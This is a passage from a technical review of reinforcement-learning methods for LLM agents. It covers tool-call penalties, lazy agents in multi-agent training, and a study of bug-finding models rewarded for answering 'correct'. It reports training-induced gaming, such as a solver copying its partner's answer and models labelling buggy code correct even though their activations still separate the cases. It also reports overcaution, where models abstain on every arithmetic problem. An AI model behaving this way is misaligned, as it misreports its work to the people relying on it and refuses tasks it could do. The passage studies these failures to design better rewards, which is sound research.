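The researchers also flipped some of the labels at random. On the three-attribute task, success fell from 80.3% to 40.0% with a tenth of the labels flipped, but was 65.0% with a fifth flipped. With half flipped, the labels contain no information, yet the agent still scored 30.3%, 12 points above PPO. Results evidently vary by ten points or more for reasons unrelated to the labels. Chance could explain part of the small gains on MediQ and easy fault-finding, but most of the gains on the preference tasks are too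 large for that.

An agent can stay active while avoiding part of its job. In the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, a customer-service test, both the agent and the simulated customer can carry out repairs. Under PPO, a 14-billion-parameter agent increasingly told the customer what to do and used its own tools less. This solved some tasks, but those that needed the agent's own tools remained hard. After 70 steps, the average reward was 0.50 with AREW and 0.20 with PPO. In a version without a customer, AREW's positive labels came from the evaluator's list of expected actions. At least in that version, AREW had information about the solution that PPO lacked, so a fair comparison would also reward PPO for the same progress.

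### A price on tools before they are useful

Agents sometimes stop calling tools even when calls carry no penalty. *ParaVT* (2026) reports that ordinary GRPO reduced a video question-answering agent's average from 2.5 tool calls per rollout to none within seven training steps. In *Diversity Over Frequency* (2026), an agent stopped zooming in on parts of an image while its accuracy rose, so some of this avoidance may have been warranted. The paper suggests that the agent stopped because answering directly takes fewer steps. *PyVision-RL* (Zhao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats the decline of tool use as a failure, which it calls interaction collapse, and counters it with a reward that accumulates with tool use.

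Training can also penalize tool calls because agents make more of them when they are struggling. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes a 3-billion-parameter model whose wrong attempts at mathematics problems contained more calls than its correct ones. When every step of a failed rollout shares the same negative advantage, much of that penalty falls on the calls. The model's accuracy fell and fewer of its calls ran successfully, but counting calls would not have revealed the problem because the model called tools about as often as before.

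Developers often penalize each tool call to curb waste. The penalty most affects an agent that hasn't yet learned what tools are good for. In *Learning When Not to Act*, Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen2.5-7B on questions that combine several facts, scoring each answer from 0 to 100 by its overlap with the correct one. Without tools, the untrained model averaged 12.2. The last column of the table below subtracts an illustrative penalty of 2 points per search.

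| Model with search | Score | Searches per question | Score after charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2 | 2.54 | 6.1 |
| After GRPO | 46.8 | 2.87 | 41.1 |

Before training, searching slightly lowered the agent's score even without a penalty. Adding a 2-point penalty at that stage makes answering from memory look twice as good as searching, but after training the same penalty is trivial. A trainer who introduces the penalty at the start may therefore teach the agent to avoid a tool that would later have raised its score severalfold. GRPO may have improved other skills too, so searching may not account for the whole increase.

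Chen and colleagues make this argument but don't test it, since none of their runs applies a flat penalty from the start. The closest evidence is in *RLVP* (2026), which studies penalties for breaking rules during a task. When every rollout in a group fails, the easiest way to avoid the penalty is to stop acting. When training used the penalty without an outcome reward, success fell to zero with every random seed. *RLVP* recommends keeping the outcome reward as the main signal and pairing the penalty with credit for correct actions.

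### Charging only when the agent can afford it

EAPO, the method in *Learning When Not to Act*, makes the charge depend on how often the model already succeeds. It samples 16 rollouts per question and forbids tools in at least two of them, which shows whether the model can manage alone. The reward for each rollout is then

[d + (1 − d) · e^(−β(c − c_min))] · R

where R is the original reward, c is the number of calls in the rollout, and c_min is the smallest number of calls in any correct rollout for the same question. The difficulty d is the share of rollouts that failed, and β, set to 1, controls the strength of the charge. A correct rollout without tools always keeps its full reward.

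For a right answer that took two more calls than necessary, the charge grows as the model improves:

| Correct rollouts out of 16 | Difficulty d | Reward for a right answer with two extra calls |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.875 | 0.89 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| 14 | 0.125 | 0.24 |

The factor multiplies the reward, so a wrong answer earns zero however many calls the agent made. The penalty therefore gives the agent no reason to avoid tools on questions it always gets wrong, but it can be severe on easy questions. If seven of the 14 correct rollouts in the last row used two extra calls and the other seven used none, the seven with extra calls would have a standard GRPO advantage of about −0.73 despite their correct answers.

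The factor in the formula shrinks penalties as well as rewards. Badly formatted outputs get an R of −1, so in the last row a malformed output with two extra calls would lose only 0.24. Applying the factor only to positive rewards would fix this.

The results compare EAPO with ordinary GRPO, averaged over five mathematics tests and four sets of knowledge questions:

| Model and tasks | GRPO score | GRPO calls | EAPO score | EAPO calls |
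|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, mathematics | 51.7 | 1.13 | 55.0 | 0.97 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, knowledge | 36.3 | 2.54 | 42.9 | 2.01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, mathematics | 60.2 | 0.96 | 63.5 | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, knowledge | 46.8 | 2.87 | 51.6 | 2.08 |

EAPO clearly reduced searches. When Chen and colleagues removed the tool-call penalty from the 7B run, searches on one set of knowledge questions rose from 1.99 to 3.49 per question and the score fell from 54.1 to 51.2. The evidence that the agent learned when to work without tools is weaker for mathematics. Before EAPO training, the 7B model solved 90.2% of GSM8K's school problems without tools, but after training it still made 1.01 calls per problem.

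Leaving out the supervised warm-up on examples of tool use caused the largest drop in the study. The score on the same knowledge questions fell from 54.1 to 32.7. The agent still made about two searches per question but got much less from them. Varying β made little difference in roughly the first 25 training steps, which is what the formula predicts while most rollouts fail. Very large values eventually lowered accuracy.

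### When a model already encodes the need for a tool

A developer might not need to penalize tool calls. Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, ran six models on easy, medium and hard tasks in 18 simulated settings. They labelled a task as needing a tool if the model failed it without one. They trained a linear classifier to predict this label from the model's hidden states (the internal numerical values it computes from the prompt) before the model wrote anything. Given one task that needed a tool and one that didn't, the classifier scored the one that needed a tool higher 89–96% of the time, depending on the model.

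Some of the classifier's performance may come from recognizing kinds of task, since the hard ones involve invented facts or enormous numbers. But it also ranked tasks of the same difficulty correctly 83–96% of the time, so it was not only separating easy tasks from hard ones.

The models' behaviour was much less discriminating. The smallest model made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks. Telling models that tools were expensive reduced both necessary and unnecessary calls, and for one 4-billion-parameter model, each call avoided lowered accuracy about two and a half times as much on hard tasks as on easy ones. Asking Llama-3.1-8B to reason first about whether it needed a tool cut its accuracy from 79.5% to 31.2%, because it described calls without validly making them.

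Sun and colleagues instead use the classifier to choose the first sentence of the response, such as a statement that the model can solve the task directly. This cut tool calls by 38% and lowered accuracy by 1.7%, without reinforcement learning. EAPO relies on much the same information, since its tool-free rollouts also test whether the model can succeed without tools. If the hidden states already contain that information, the penalty on tool calls mainly has to train the model to act on it, and a mild penalty may be enough.

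Forcing some tool-free rollouts also ensures that every group contains both choices. In *Why2Speak*, Mendi and Bent (2026) trained an assistant to decide when to speak in a group conversation. They found no reliable gain from GRPO, partly because rollouts that all made the same wrong choice provided no signal.

A tool's benefit can also depend on another tool. *Scores Are Not Decisions* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies how many tools an agent should receive before it starts. Compared with stopping immediately, adding one more tool is worthwhile only if its expected gain divided by its cost reaches a set threshold. But if a task needs both a customer database and a refund tool, the first adds nothing without the second, so a rule that looks only one step ahead would stop too soon. The paper's method therefore compares stopping now with the best result from adding any number of further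 tools. In live tests, it gave the agent 37% fewer tools with about the same success. A per-call penalty during training can similarly discourage a first search that only becomes useful after a second.

### Two agents with one score

When two agents share a reward, one can be rewarded for the other's work. In *Unlocking the Power of Multi-Agent LLM for Reasoning*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) examined ReMA, a system in which a planner directs a solver through a mathematics problem. One model plays both roles under different instructions. Training used multi-turn GRPO with a reward based only on the final answer.

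One example problem was to count the arrangements of the letters in "ELLIPSE". The planner overlooked the repeated E and worked out 2,520 itself. The solver returned a blank and then copied the planner's number. The right answer is 1,260, which the solver might have found if it had counted the letters.

Zhang and colleagues measured this laziness by blocking the model's attention to one step and recording how much its predictions for the next step changed. Before training, the planner and the solver both had substantial influence. During ReMA training, the solver's influence rose slightly and then fell almost to zero, while the planner's grew. The reward of the 7-billion-parameter system collapsed to zero after about 150 training steps.

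The researchers trace the laziness to a detail of the loss. Multi-turn GRPO divides each rollout's contribution by its number of turns T, so that long conversations don't dominate training. Each turn is then pushed in proportion to

advantage / T

If a two-turn rollout and a six-turn rollout both succeed with an advantage of 1, each turn gets 1/2 in the short rollout and 1/6 in the long one. Zhang and colleagues prove that the shorter rollout has the larger effect unless the longer one's update is large enough to offset the division. In the first 20 training steps, rollouts with blank or copied messages did have fewer turns.

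They add that when a short and a long rollout both fail, the short one is penalized less, but their formula implies the opposite. With an advantage of −1, each turn of the short rollout gets −1/2 and each turn of the long one gets −1/6. If only length mattered, and lazy and diligent rollouts succeeded equally often, these effects would cancel on average.

Dividing the advantage by the number of turns favours laziness when successes are short and failures are long. Suppose that after a blank message, the planner solves the problem alone in two turns half the time and fails after six turns otherwise. A full solution also succeeds half the time but always takes six turns. With advantages of 1 for success and −1 for failure, both choices average zero before the division. Afterwards, the blank message averages (1/2 − 1/6)/2 = 0.17 and the full solution still averages zero. The study does not report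 how length varied with success, so this is only a possible explanation.

Telling the solver never to give a trivial response raised accuracy on one mathematics test only from 74.4% to 75.6%. Using a separate model to score each turn made results worse, and training collapsed after about 30 steps. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to reward hacking, but their printed formula adds the score to the probability ratio used in the update instead of to the advantage, which could have destabilized training by itself.

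### Credit for influence and for starting again

Their own method, Dr. MAMR, removes the division by T and adds credit for influence. The basic measure asks how much a step changes the probability of the message that follows:

influence = log p(next message | full history) − log p(next message | history without the step)

If a step raises the probability of the next message from 10% to 20%, its influence is log 2, or 0.69. A blank message scores about zero, and so does a copy, because the original is still in the history. (The paper prints the subtraction in the opposite order, which would penalize influence. The solver's influence rose during training, so the software probably used the intended order.)

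An estimate of a step's influence from one rollout is noisy and depends on wording. Zhang and colleagues therefore use a small model to find steps with similar meanings in different rollouts, and average their influence. They compare this to the Shapley value, a method from game theory that divides a group's earnings by averaging what each member adds to every possible subgroup. The resemblance is loose, since Dr. MAMR removes only one step at a time and measures the effect only on the next message.

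More active agents also have longer conversations, in which an early mistake can mislead everything after it. Dr. MAMR lets the solver issue a restart command, which tells it to discard its earlier work and begin again. The solver first learns this command from examples in which GPT-4o inserted mistakes followed by a restart. To score a restart during training, the method hides the solver's earlier work and checks whether the final answer becomes more or less likely:

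| Final answer | Effect of hiding earlier work | Reward for restarting |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Answer becomes more likely | +1 |
| Right | Answer becomes less likely | −1 |
| Wrong | Answer becomes less likely | +1 |
| Wrong | Answer becomes more likely | −1 |

The reward is positive when the earlier work was leading the model away from a right answer or towards a wrong one. Only the step that restarts receives it, so it doesn't directly reinforce writing nonsense just to discard it later.

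The method standardizes the influence and restart scores separately, multiplies each by 0.1 and adds them to the usual advantage. Even when all rollouts fail, influence counts only a tenth as much as an outcome normally would. Wang's ALFWorld training instead combined the rewards before standardizing them, which allowed a tiny prediction reward to dominate the training signal.

The 7-billion-parameter system averaged 58.4% over seven mathematics tests, compared with 52.0% for ReMA and 55.1% for a single agent trained with GRPO. The ablations used four of these tests:

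| Version | AIME 2024 | AMC 2023 | Gaokao 2023 | OlympiadBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent, GRPO | 16.7% | 55.0% | 64.6% | 48.6% |
| ReMA | 13.3% | 50.0% | 57.9% | 42.6% |
| Dr. MAMR | 20.0% | 62.5% | 65.2% | 52.3% |
| With division by T | 13.3% | 55.0% | 63.6% | 47.9% |
| Without influence credit | 13.3% | 52.5% | 63.4% | 45.3% |
| Without restarts | 16.7% | 57.5% | 63.9% | 50.6% |

Keeping the division by T or leaving out influence credit made the pair no better than a single agent on any of the four tests. Removing restarts reduced performance less. AIME has only 30 problems, so a fall from 20.0% to 13.3% means two fewer correct answers, but scores on OlympiadBench also fell. The results support removing the division and adding influence credit, though they don't confirm the researchers' explanation of why dividing by T causes laziness.

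### How useless activity could earn credit

Each of these remedies encourages activity, or at least discourages it less, so an agent might act when it doesn't need to. The risk is greatest when every tool call is rewarded. *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that rewarding all tool calls produced many redundant ones, while rewarding only calls that affected the answer made the agent tend to avoid tools. Its solution was to reward tool use in a first stage and only accuracy in a second, where the agent still made three to five calls per problem. Even a bonus limited to correct answers can encourage unnecessary calls. In *What Does Vision Tool-Use Reinforcement Learning Really Learn?* (2026), a bonus of 0.1 for correct answers that used a tool also increased calls on problems the model could solve without one.

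AREW's credit for information is harder to accumulate, because the positive adjustments in a rollout add up to λ whether the agent asks one informative question or ten. The slide agent, by contrast, got its bonus again for every review. But AREW's label may not distinguish relevant information from irrelevant. A question about childhood illnesses can reveal new clinical facts that have no bearing on the diagnosis, and training would then make it more likely and questions that revealed nothing less likely. Penalizing repeated observations, as in *Productive State-Space Exploration for Multi-turn RL in LLM Agents*, wouldn't help, because the irrelevant facts are new. Labelling the agent's updates is a better safeguard, since an irrelevant fact shouldn't raise its confidence in the correct answer. However, that requires a known answer during training, and an agent that already knew the answer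 could earn credit by starting with low confidence and raising it a little each turn.

A delayed penalty is the hardest of the three to exploit because, apart from the oddity with malformed outputs, it never rewards activity. But it can leave existing waste in place. EAPO counts extra calls from the shortest correct rollout in the group, so if a question needs one search and every correct rollout makes three, the two unnecessary searches are not penalized. The forced tool-free rollouts expose this waste only on questions that the model can answer without tools. *Synthesize and Reward* (2026) avoids the problem by taking the number of necessary calls from a reference solution and penalizing only calls beyond one and a half times that number. A task that needs four calls allows six without penalty, which leaves room for a check or a retry, but the developer must have a reference solution for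 every task.

A reward for influence is the easiest to earn without helping. An agent can strongly influence its partner by making a confident mistake that the partner repeats, or by giving an arbitrary instruction that the partner follows. In Dr. MAMR, the same model writes the messages and supplies the probabilities used to measure their effect, so training could raise the influence score by making one role easier for the other to sway. The reward for the final answer counters this only when some rollouts succeed and others fail.

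Influence credit also penalizes an agent for doing nothing when nothing more is needed. If the planner has already solved a problem correctly, the solver should just report the answer, but a copied message has almost no influence and would score below average. EAPO gives full reward to a correct answer reached without tools, and AREW makes no adjustment when the agent is right not to ask a question. A developer using influence credit could get a similar effect by not applying it to any step that follows a correct solution. A program can check whether a solution is correct in mathematics, but often not in open-ended work.

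## A bug-finding model that is paid for saying the code is correct

Tests can prove that a program has a bug but not that it is correct. If the reward relies on tests to judge a model's verdicts, the model is therefore also rewarded for calling a buggy program correct whenever the tests miss the bug. In *Honesty Is a Race*, Bottman and Oblomkov (2026) studied how much larger the reward for finding a bug must be before training stops favouring the verdict "correct" for buggy programs.

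The model reads a short Python function with its specification and answers CORRECT or BUGGY. If it answers BUGGY, it must also give a counterexample, a call on which the function fails. For example, one function should return the nth term of an arithmetic progression but computes a + (n − 2)·d instead of a + (n − 1)·d. With a = 1, n = 5 and d = 2, it returns 7 instead of 9. A checker runs the correct and buggy versions on this call and accepts the counterexample because the results differ.

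| Answer | On a correct program | On a buggy program |
|---|---|---|
| CORRECT | b | b |
| BUGGY with a valid counterexample | Cannot happen | r |
| BUGGY with an invalid counterexample | 0 | 0 |

In the code runs, b was 0.3 and r varied between runs. The researchers had tests that would have exposed every bug, but they deliberately left them out of the reward so that each buggy program stands in for one whose bug the tests miss. Answering CORRECT is then like doing nothing on τ-bench, which passes some tasks. The answer receives a reward of b both on a correct program, where inaction is warranted, and on a buggy one, where it is a degenerate no-op.

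### How much a counterexample must earn

Let p be the share of the model's counterexamples that the checker accepts on buggy programs. A failed attempt costs nothing, so by the break-even formula (b + c)/(r + c), finding bugs pays better only if

p·r/b > 1

The same comparison, between p·r and b, gives the direction of a GRPO update. Suppose that k of the n rollouts for a buggy program answer CORRECT and the rest answer BUGGY. The expected group mean is [k·b + (n − k)·p·r]/n, and subtracting it leaves these average advantages:

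CORRECT: (n − k)/n · (b − p·r)

BUGGY: k/n · (p·r − b)

As long as a group contains both answers, training on average favours whichever earns more reward. The mix of answers affects only how strongly training favours it.

The researchers first fine-tuned one of the models, the 3-billion-parameter code model Qwen2.5-Coder-3B, on examples of the task. Its p was 0.735, so r/b must exceed 1/0.735, or about 1.36. With b = 0.3, the reward for a valid counterexample must be more than 0.408. If it is only 0.388, a group with four CORRECT answers, three valid counterexamples and one invalid one has a mean reward of 0.2955. Each CORRECT answer then gets an advantage of 0.0045 and the four BUGGY answers average −0.0045, so the update slightly favours not looking for the bug, even though three of the four attempts to find it worked.

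Standard GRPO subtracts the group mean and divides by the standard deviation, but these runs only subtracted the mean. The division would change the threshold, because it magnifies BUGGY's small lead in groups where every counterexample is valid. Bottman and Oblomkov calculate that it would lower the required r/b for one of their other models from about 1.3 to about 1. They did not train any model with the division, so the figure of 1.36 may not hold for a developer who uses standard GRPO.

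### The pull of programs that really are correct

Half of the training programs had no bug. On these BUGGY earns nothing, so training pushes the model towards CORRECT. The same weights produce the verdict on every program, so part of this push carries over to the buggy ones. For a single small update, Bottman and Oblomkov derive the condition under which the model becomes more likely to answer BUGGY on buggy programs:

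p̃·r/b > 1 + κ, where κ = s · (W_o·c)/(W_t·b)

Here h is the probability that the model answers BUGGY on a given program. The product h(1 − h) is 0.25 when both verdicts are equally likely and close to zero when one is nearly certain, because the program's rollouts then agree and give no signal about the verdict. W_t is the sum of these products over the buggy programs, and W_o is the sum over the correct ones. The success rate p̃ is an average weighted by the same products, so it mostly reflects programs on which the model still gives both verdicts. On the correct programs, c is the reward for the right verdict minus the reward for the wrong one, which for code is b. The parameter s measures how far an update on a correct program moves the verdict on a buggy one, compared with an update on another buggy program. It would be 0 if the model's verdicts on the two kinds of program were independent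 and 1 if every update moved all verdicts equally.

For the 3B coder, s was 0.89 and W_o/W_t was 1.04, so κ was about 0.92. With p̃ at 0.67, the model starts finding more bugs from the first step only if r/b exceeds 1.92/0.67, or about 2.9. This threshold is more than twice the baseline of 1.36, and equals about 2.1 on the simpler scale of p·r/b.

Both sides of the condition change during training. The pull κ shrinks as the model's answers on correct programs become nearly unanimous, and p̃ can rise as its counterexamples improve. If p·r/b is between 1 and 2.1, the model should therefore drift towards CORRECT at first and back away from it later, provided it still tries some counterexamples.

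The coder did this at a ratio of 1.25. The share of buggy programs it called buggy fell from 66% to 26% after ten steps and to zero after thirty. It was still 1% at step 60, then rose to 32% at step 80 and 39% at step 100. At a ratio of 0.95 the share also fell to zero by step 20, but it stayed there. Anyone who compared the two runs at step 40 would have seen the same failure in both. (The shares come from the model's most likely answer. Training samples less likely answers too, which is how a model at zero can still earn a reward for a counterexample.)

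### Seven tests of the threshold

The main experiments replaced code with Datalog, a simple logic language. In each task, the model gets some facts and rules and must decide whether a given goal follows from them. It can answer DERIVABLE with a proof, or UNDERIVABLE with a list of everything that does follow. A program can check both the proof and the list, but DERIVABLE without a valid proof still earned 0.6, so that this answer would stand in for CORRECT. A valid proof earned 1 and a valid list earned r.

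They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on goals whose proofs were two or three levels deep. In two further conditions, they first put the model through "sharpening", a training phase that rewards only valid certificates and raises p. The remaining conditions, of seven in total, used two code models and a smaller model that could abstain on school arithmetic.

A run survived if the model still gave the verdict that takes work (BUGGY, UNDERIVABLE or an answer) on at least 60% of the test cases that called for it. It collapsed if that share was 20% or less. The last two columns give the nearest values of p·r/b at which all runs with a checker collapsed or survived:

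| Condition | p | All collapsed at | All survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datalog, two levels | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Datalog, two levels, sharpened | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Datalog, three levels | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Datalog, three levels, sharpened | 0.77 | None | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Code, Phi-3.5-mini | 0.708 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
| Arithmetic with abstention | 0.701 | 0.78 | 0.94 |

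No run with a ratio above 1 had collapsed by the end of training in any condition, which is a good result for a formula without fitted constants. The support is weaker for code than for Datalog because, at a ratio of 1.25, the coder ended training at 39% and Phi at 49%, so neither had collapsed or survived. Every code run also used a single random seed, and four of the nine other limits in the table rest on one run each.

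The Datalog runs also include a comparison in which sharpening raised p while the payoffs stayed the same. With r/b at 1.39, the three-level model had a ratio of 0.92 before sharpening and survived in none of three runs. After sharpening, the ratio was 1.07 and the model survived in all three. Sharpening also settled the model's verdicts on derivable goals, which lowers κ, so the higher p may not explain the whole difference.

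### Paying at random

The two-level Datalog model and the arithmetic model did not collapse when p·r/b was slightly below 1, although the baseline predicts collapse there. Bottman and Oblomkov attribute this to improvement during training. A checker rewards only valid certificates, so the model gets better at producing them, and p·r/b may rise above 1 before the model stops attempting them.

To test this on Datalog, a lottery replaced the checker in some runs. When the model answered UNDERIVABLE on an underivable goal, the lottery gave a reward of r with a fixed probability equal to the starting p, whether or not the certificate was valid. The average reward was initially the same as with the checker, but better certificates did not increase it.

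In four runs with the checker at a ratio of 0.95, the two-level model gave the right verdict on 68–85% of underivable goals after 160 steps, compared with 0–1% in the four lottery runs. In the nine matched pairs below the threshold, five of the runs with a checker survived, two collapsed and two ended in between, while all nine lottery runs collapsed. Random reward was not harmful in itself, since both lottery runs above the threshold survived.

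In the four checked runs at 0.95, the share of valid certificates rose from 77% to 86–87%, which brought the ratio to about 1.06. The model could have raised this share by attempting only easy goals, so the researchers compared its certificates with the starting model's on the same goals. In training, about one point of the difference came from the choice of goals and about eleven came from better certificates on the same goals.

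Improvement can make up only a small shortfall. At a ratio of 0.80, the share of valid certificates would have had to reach 97% to make up the difference, and every run collapsed. At 0.93, one of two checked runs survived, although the two looked alike for the first thirty steps. Bottman and Oblomkov built a simulation of this race and recorded its forecast for the three-level model at 0.92 before those runs finished. The simulation gave each checked run a 4–13% chance of surviving and predicted that every lottery run would collapse. None of the three checked runs survived, though they ended at 20–47%. The three lottery runs ended at 0–0.2%.

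The collapsed models had learned to answer DERIVABLE for every goal, but their activations still contained the information needed to tell derivable goals from underivable ones. Before reinforcement learning, the researchers had trained a linear classifier to predict from the model's activations whether a goal was derivable. They applied it unchanged to ten two-level models that had collapsed. Given one derivable goal and one underivable goal, it scored the derivable one higher 92–99% of the time.

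### When a higher reward makes the model worse

The push towards BUGGY on buggy programs carries over to correct ones, where BUGGY is wrong, so a larger r can do harm that the baseline doesn't predict. Using measurements of how updates affect each other, Bottman and Oblomkov calculated that this push would outweigh the reward for leaving correct programs alone once p·r/b exceeded about 2.15–2.2. They ran both code models below and above that threshold. The last column of the table below averages the two shares, which equals accuracy on a test set with equal numbers of buggy and correct programs.

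| Model and ratio | Buggy called buggy | Correct called correct | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, before training | 66% | 80% | 73% |
| Coder, 0.95 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| Coder, 1.25 | 39% | 97% | 68% |
| Coder, 2 | 74% | 79% | 76.5% |
| Coder, 3 | 93% | 45% | 69% |
| Phi, before training | 65% | 74% | 69.5% |
| Phi, 0.95 | 3% | 100% | 51.5% |
| Phi, 2 | 66% | 78% | 72% |
| Phi, 3 | 87% | 52% | 69.5% |

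At a ratio of 3, both models labeled about half of the correct programs buggy. The coder had been worse earlier in the run, when it recognized only 13% of correct programs as correct. In these runs, the ceiling was somewhere between 2 and 3, which agrees with the calculation but does not test it closely.

Even at the best ratio, the average rose by only 2.5 to 3.5 points, little more than sampling error on 337 programs of each kind. The reward mostly changed the balance between missed bugs and false alarms. At a ratio of 2, training did increase the share of valid counterexamples, from 73% to 80% for the coder and from 71% to 77% for Phi.

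The ceiling for code is also very close to 2.1, the ratio above which the model finds more bugs from the first step, so almost no ratio avoids both the early dip and false alarms. Leaving correct programs out of training removes the dip but causes many more false alarms. When the researchers did this with the coder at a ratio of 1.25, it called 92% of buggy programs buggy after ten steps. After thirty steps it called every program buggy, including the correct ones.

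Program repair has a similar problem. In *PreciseCoder*, Zhan, Chai and colleagues (2026) trained models to fix small bugs with a reward that depended only on whether the tests passed, then asked them to debug programs that had no bug. The share of these programs that a 4-billion-parameter model left unchanged fell from 30.6% before training to 19.3% after it. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the share fell from 31.1% to 26.9%. Adding a reward for edits that tests confirm to be necessary raised these shares to 48.0% and 45.8% and kept the rate of successful repairs about the same. The models never trained on correct programs, so they learned to leave more correct code unchanged because needless edits lowered their reward, not because they had seen examples where no edit was needed.

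### Generous, then cut

A designer may still want a low ratio, for instance because a missed bug costs users little more than a false alarm. Bottman and Oblomkov propose reaching it in two steps:

1. Train with the checker at a generous ratio, with p·r/b above 1, until the model produces valid certificates more often.
2. Measure the new success rate p_t, and cut the ratio to the target once p_t·r/b is above 1 there.

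By the time of the cut, p has risen and κ has largely disappeared, because the model's verdicts on the other class have settled. The researchers tested the schedule on Datalog, using sharpening as the generous phase for the three-level model. The percentages are the shares of underivable goals that the model recognized, and the ratios use the value of p from before either phase.

| Task and target ratio | Target ratio from the start | Generous phase first |
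|---|---|---|
| Two levels, 0.95 | Fell to 6–48%, ended at 68–85% (four runs) | 89–99% throughout (one run) |
| Three levels, 0.92 | Fell to 4–15%, ended at 20–47% (three runs) | At least 67% throughout, ended at 78–82% (three runs) |

The three-level comparison somewhat favours the schedule because its three runs all started from the same sharpened model, which had already trained for 200 steps. The three runs without a generous phase trained for only 160 steps in total and were still rising when they ended. A run of 360 steps at the target ratio would show how much of the gain comes from the order of the rewards.

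A variant of the two-level run holds the amount of training fixed. When a lottery replaced the checker during the high-reward phase, the model's success rate stayed at 76% instead of rising to 87%. After the reward was cut and the checker restored, the share of underivable goals the model recognized fell to 29% before rising to 83% by the end. A hundred steps of high reward therefore did not prevent the dip unless the reward depended on valid certificates.

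The more the model improves, the further the ratio can fall. In the three-level runs, p rose from 0.66 to 0.77, which lowers the required r/b from 1.52 to 1.30. The coder's counterexamples were valid about 80% of the time after training, so the schedule could lower its required r/b only from 1.36 to about 1.25. The generous phase would also have to stay below the ceiling. The researchers did not test the schedule on code.

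### Abstaining on arithmetic problems

In the arithmetic condition, Qwen2.5-1.5B could answer a school mathematics problem or reply "I don't know". A right answer earned 1, abstaining earned 0, and a wrong answer cost λ. Adding λ to every reward leaves the advantages unchanged and turns these payoffs into 1 + λ, λ and 0. In the notation for code, r is then 1 + λ and b is λ, so answering pays better only if

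p·(1 + λ)/λ > 1, or λ < p/(1 − p)

The model answered 70.1% of training problems correctly, which gives a critical penalty of 2.34. Every problem had an answer, so there was no second class to pull the model towards abstaining. Bottman and Oblomkov trained it for 100 steps on either side of the critical penalty:

| Penalty λ | Multiple of the critical penalty | Accuracy needed | Test problems left unanswered |
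|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 0.25 | 37% | 1% and 3% (two runs) |
| 1.88 | 0.8 | 65% | 3% |
| 2.93 | 1.25 | 75% | 6% |
| 9.38 | 4 | 90% | At least 99% (two runs) |

At 1.25 times the critical penalty, the model kept answering because its accuracy passed the required 75% within forty steps. At four times the critical penalty, it reached only 77–80% before it stopped answering. By the end it declined even problems it had solved in all eight attempts before training. There was no lottery run for this condition, but accuracy also rose under the mildest penalty, where the model hardly abstained and so could not have raised its accuracy by skipping hard problems.

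None of these runs taught the model to abstain only on problems where its chance of success was too low to justify an answer. Below the critical penalty, it still answered most of the problems on which its success rate before training was that low. At 1.25 times that penalty, it was slightly selective, abstaining on 11% of the problems it had solved in at most five of eight attempts before training and on 1% of the others. *Abstention as an Action*, a theoretical study from August 2026, explains why penalties can lead to general refusal instead of selective abstention.

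A model's average success rate does not always predict when it will start abstaining often. In *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026), right answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1. Raising the reward for abstaining from −1 to −0.9 abruptly lowered coverage, the share of questions answered, although answering still had a higher expected reward at any accuracy above 5%. Questions that the model almost never gets right could explain such a drop.

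Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, propose changing the training objective instead of the payoffs. Success earns 1, a safe fallback such as abstaining earns b, and an error earns 0. Their method maximizes

(1 − b) · log P(success) + b · log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm gives rare successes more weight. In a group with b = 0.4 that contains one success, three errors and four fallbacks, only a quarter of the attempts succeeded, so ordinary mean-centred training gives each fallback an advantage of 0.075 and the attempts an average of −0.075. The new objective gives each fallback −0.045 and the attempts an average of 0.045, so it favours trying. It still reinforces the fallback in a group without any success.

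Arora and colleagues compared an ordinary policy-gradient method with the new objective on Minesweeper, where uncovering a mine is an error and surviving without clearing the board counts as a fallback. With b = 0.5, the model trained with the ordinary method learned to take the fallback in every game. The model trained with the new objective won 77.4% of games and hit a mine in 6.0%. Winning more than half the time was therefore possible, and the ordinary method had settled on the fallback too early. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents, and in their tasks they want the model to take the safe option when it is likely to fail.

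### Checking the safe verdict as well

The bug-finding setup is deliberately extreme because it rewards every CORRECT verdict, even on buggy programs. A real setup would at least run some tests. If the tests caught half of the bugs and the model could not predict which, calling a buggy program correct would earn b/2 on average, and the baseline for the 3B coder would fall from 1.36 to 0.68. Correct programs would still earn b and push the model toward CORRECT verdicts, so the ratio needed to avoid the early dip would fall proportionally less, from about 2.9 to 2.1.

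Bottman and Oblomkov also trained only models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, for at most 200 steps per run, on single functions and small puzzles. *Beyond the Verdict* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a 35-billion-parameter model to judge solutions to programming contests, using official tests to determine the correct verdicts. In a trial run, the reward depended only on the verdict. The no-op was to reject a program without testing it, and since 85% of the training programs were wrong, rejecting all of them was right 85% of the time. The model's tool calls fell from 4.9 per rollout to less than one, and its accuracy on separate programs stayed at 56–58%.

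The final reward gives 1 for correctly accepting a program but only 0.05 for correctly rejecting one without evidence. It adds 0.15 if the model supplies an input that the problem allows, and another 0.75 if that input makes the program fail. Always accepting would earn 0.15 on average. Always rejecting with an arbitrary legal input would earn about 0.17, so the model can still get a little reward without looking for bugs, but finding real failures earns far more. After training, the model found failing inputs for 62.7% of faulty programs, up from 40.6%. On a separate set of 900 contest programs, a third of them correct, its verdicts were right 87.4% of the time, up from 71.4%.

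Deng and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the model accepted a faulty program. On hard problems, the share of accepted programs that were correct rose from 77.8% to 81.0%, but the share of correct programs that the model accepted fell from 76.7% to 62.9%. They left this penalty out of the final reward.

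## Penalties for wrong answers that teach a model to refuse everything

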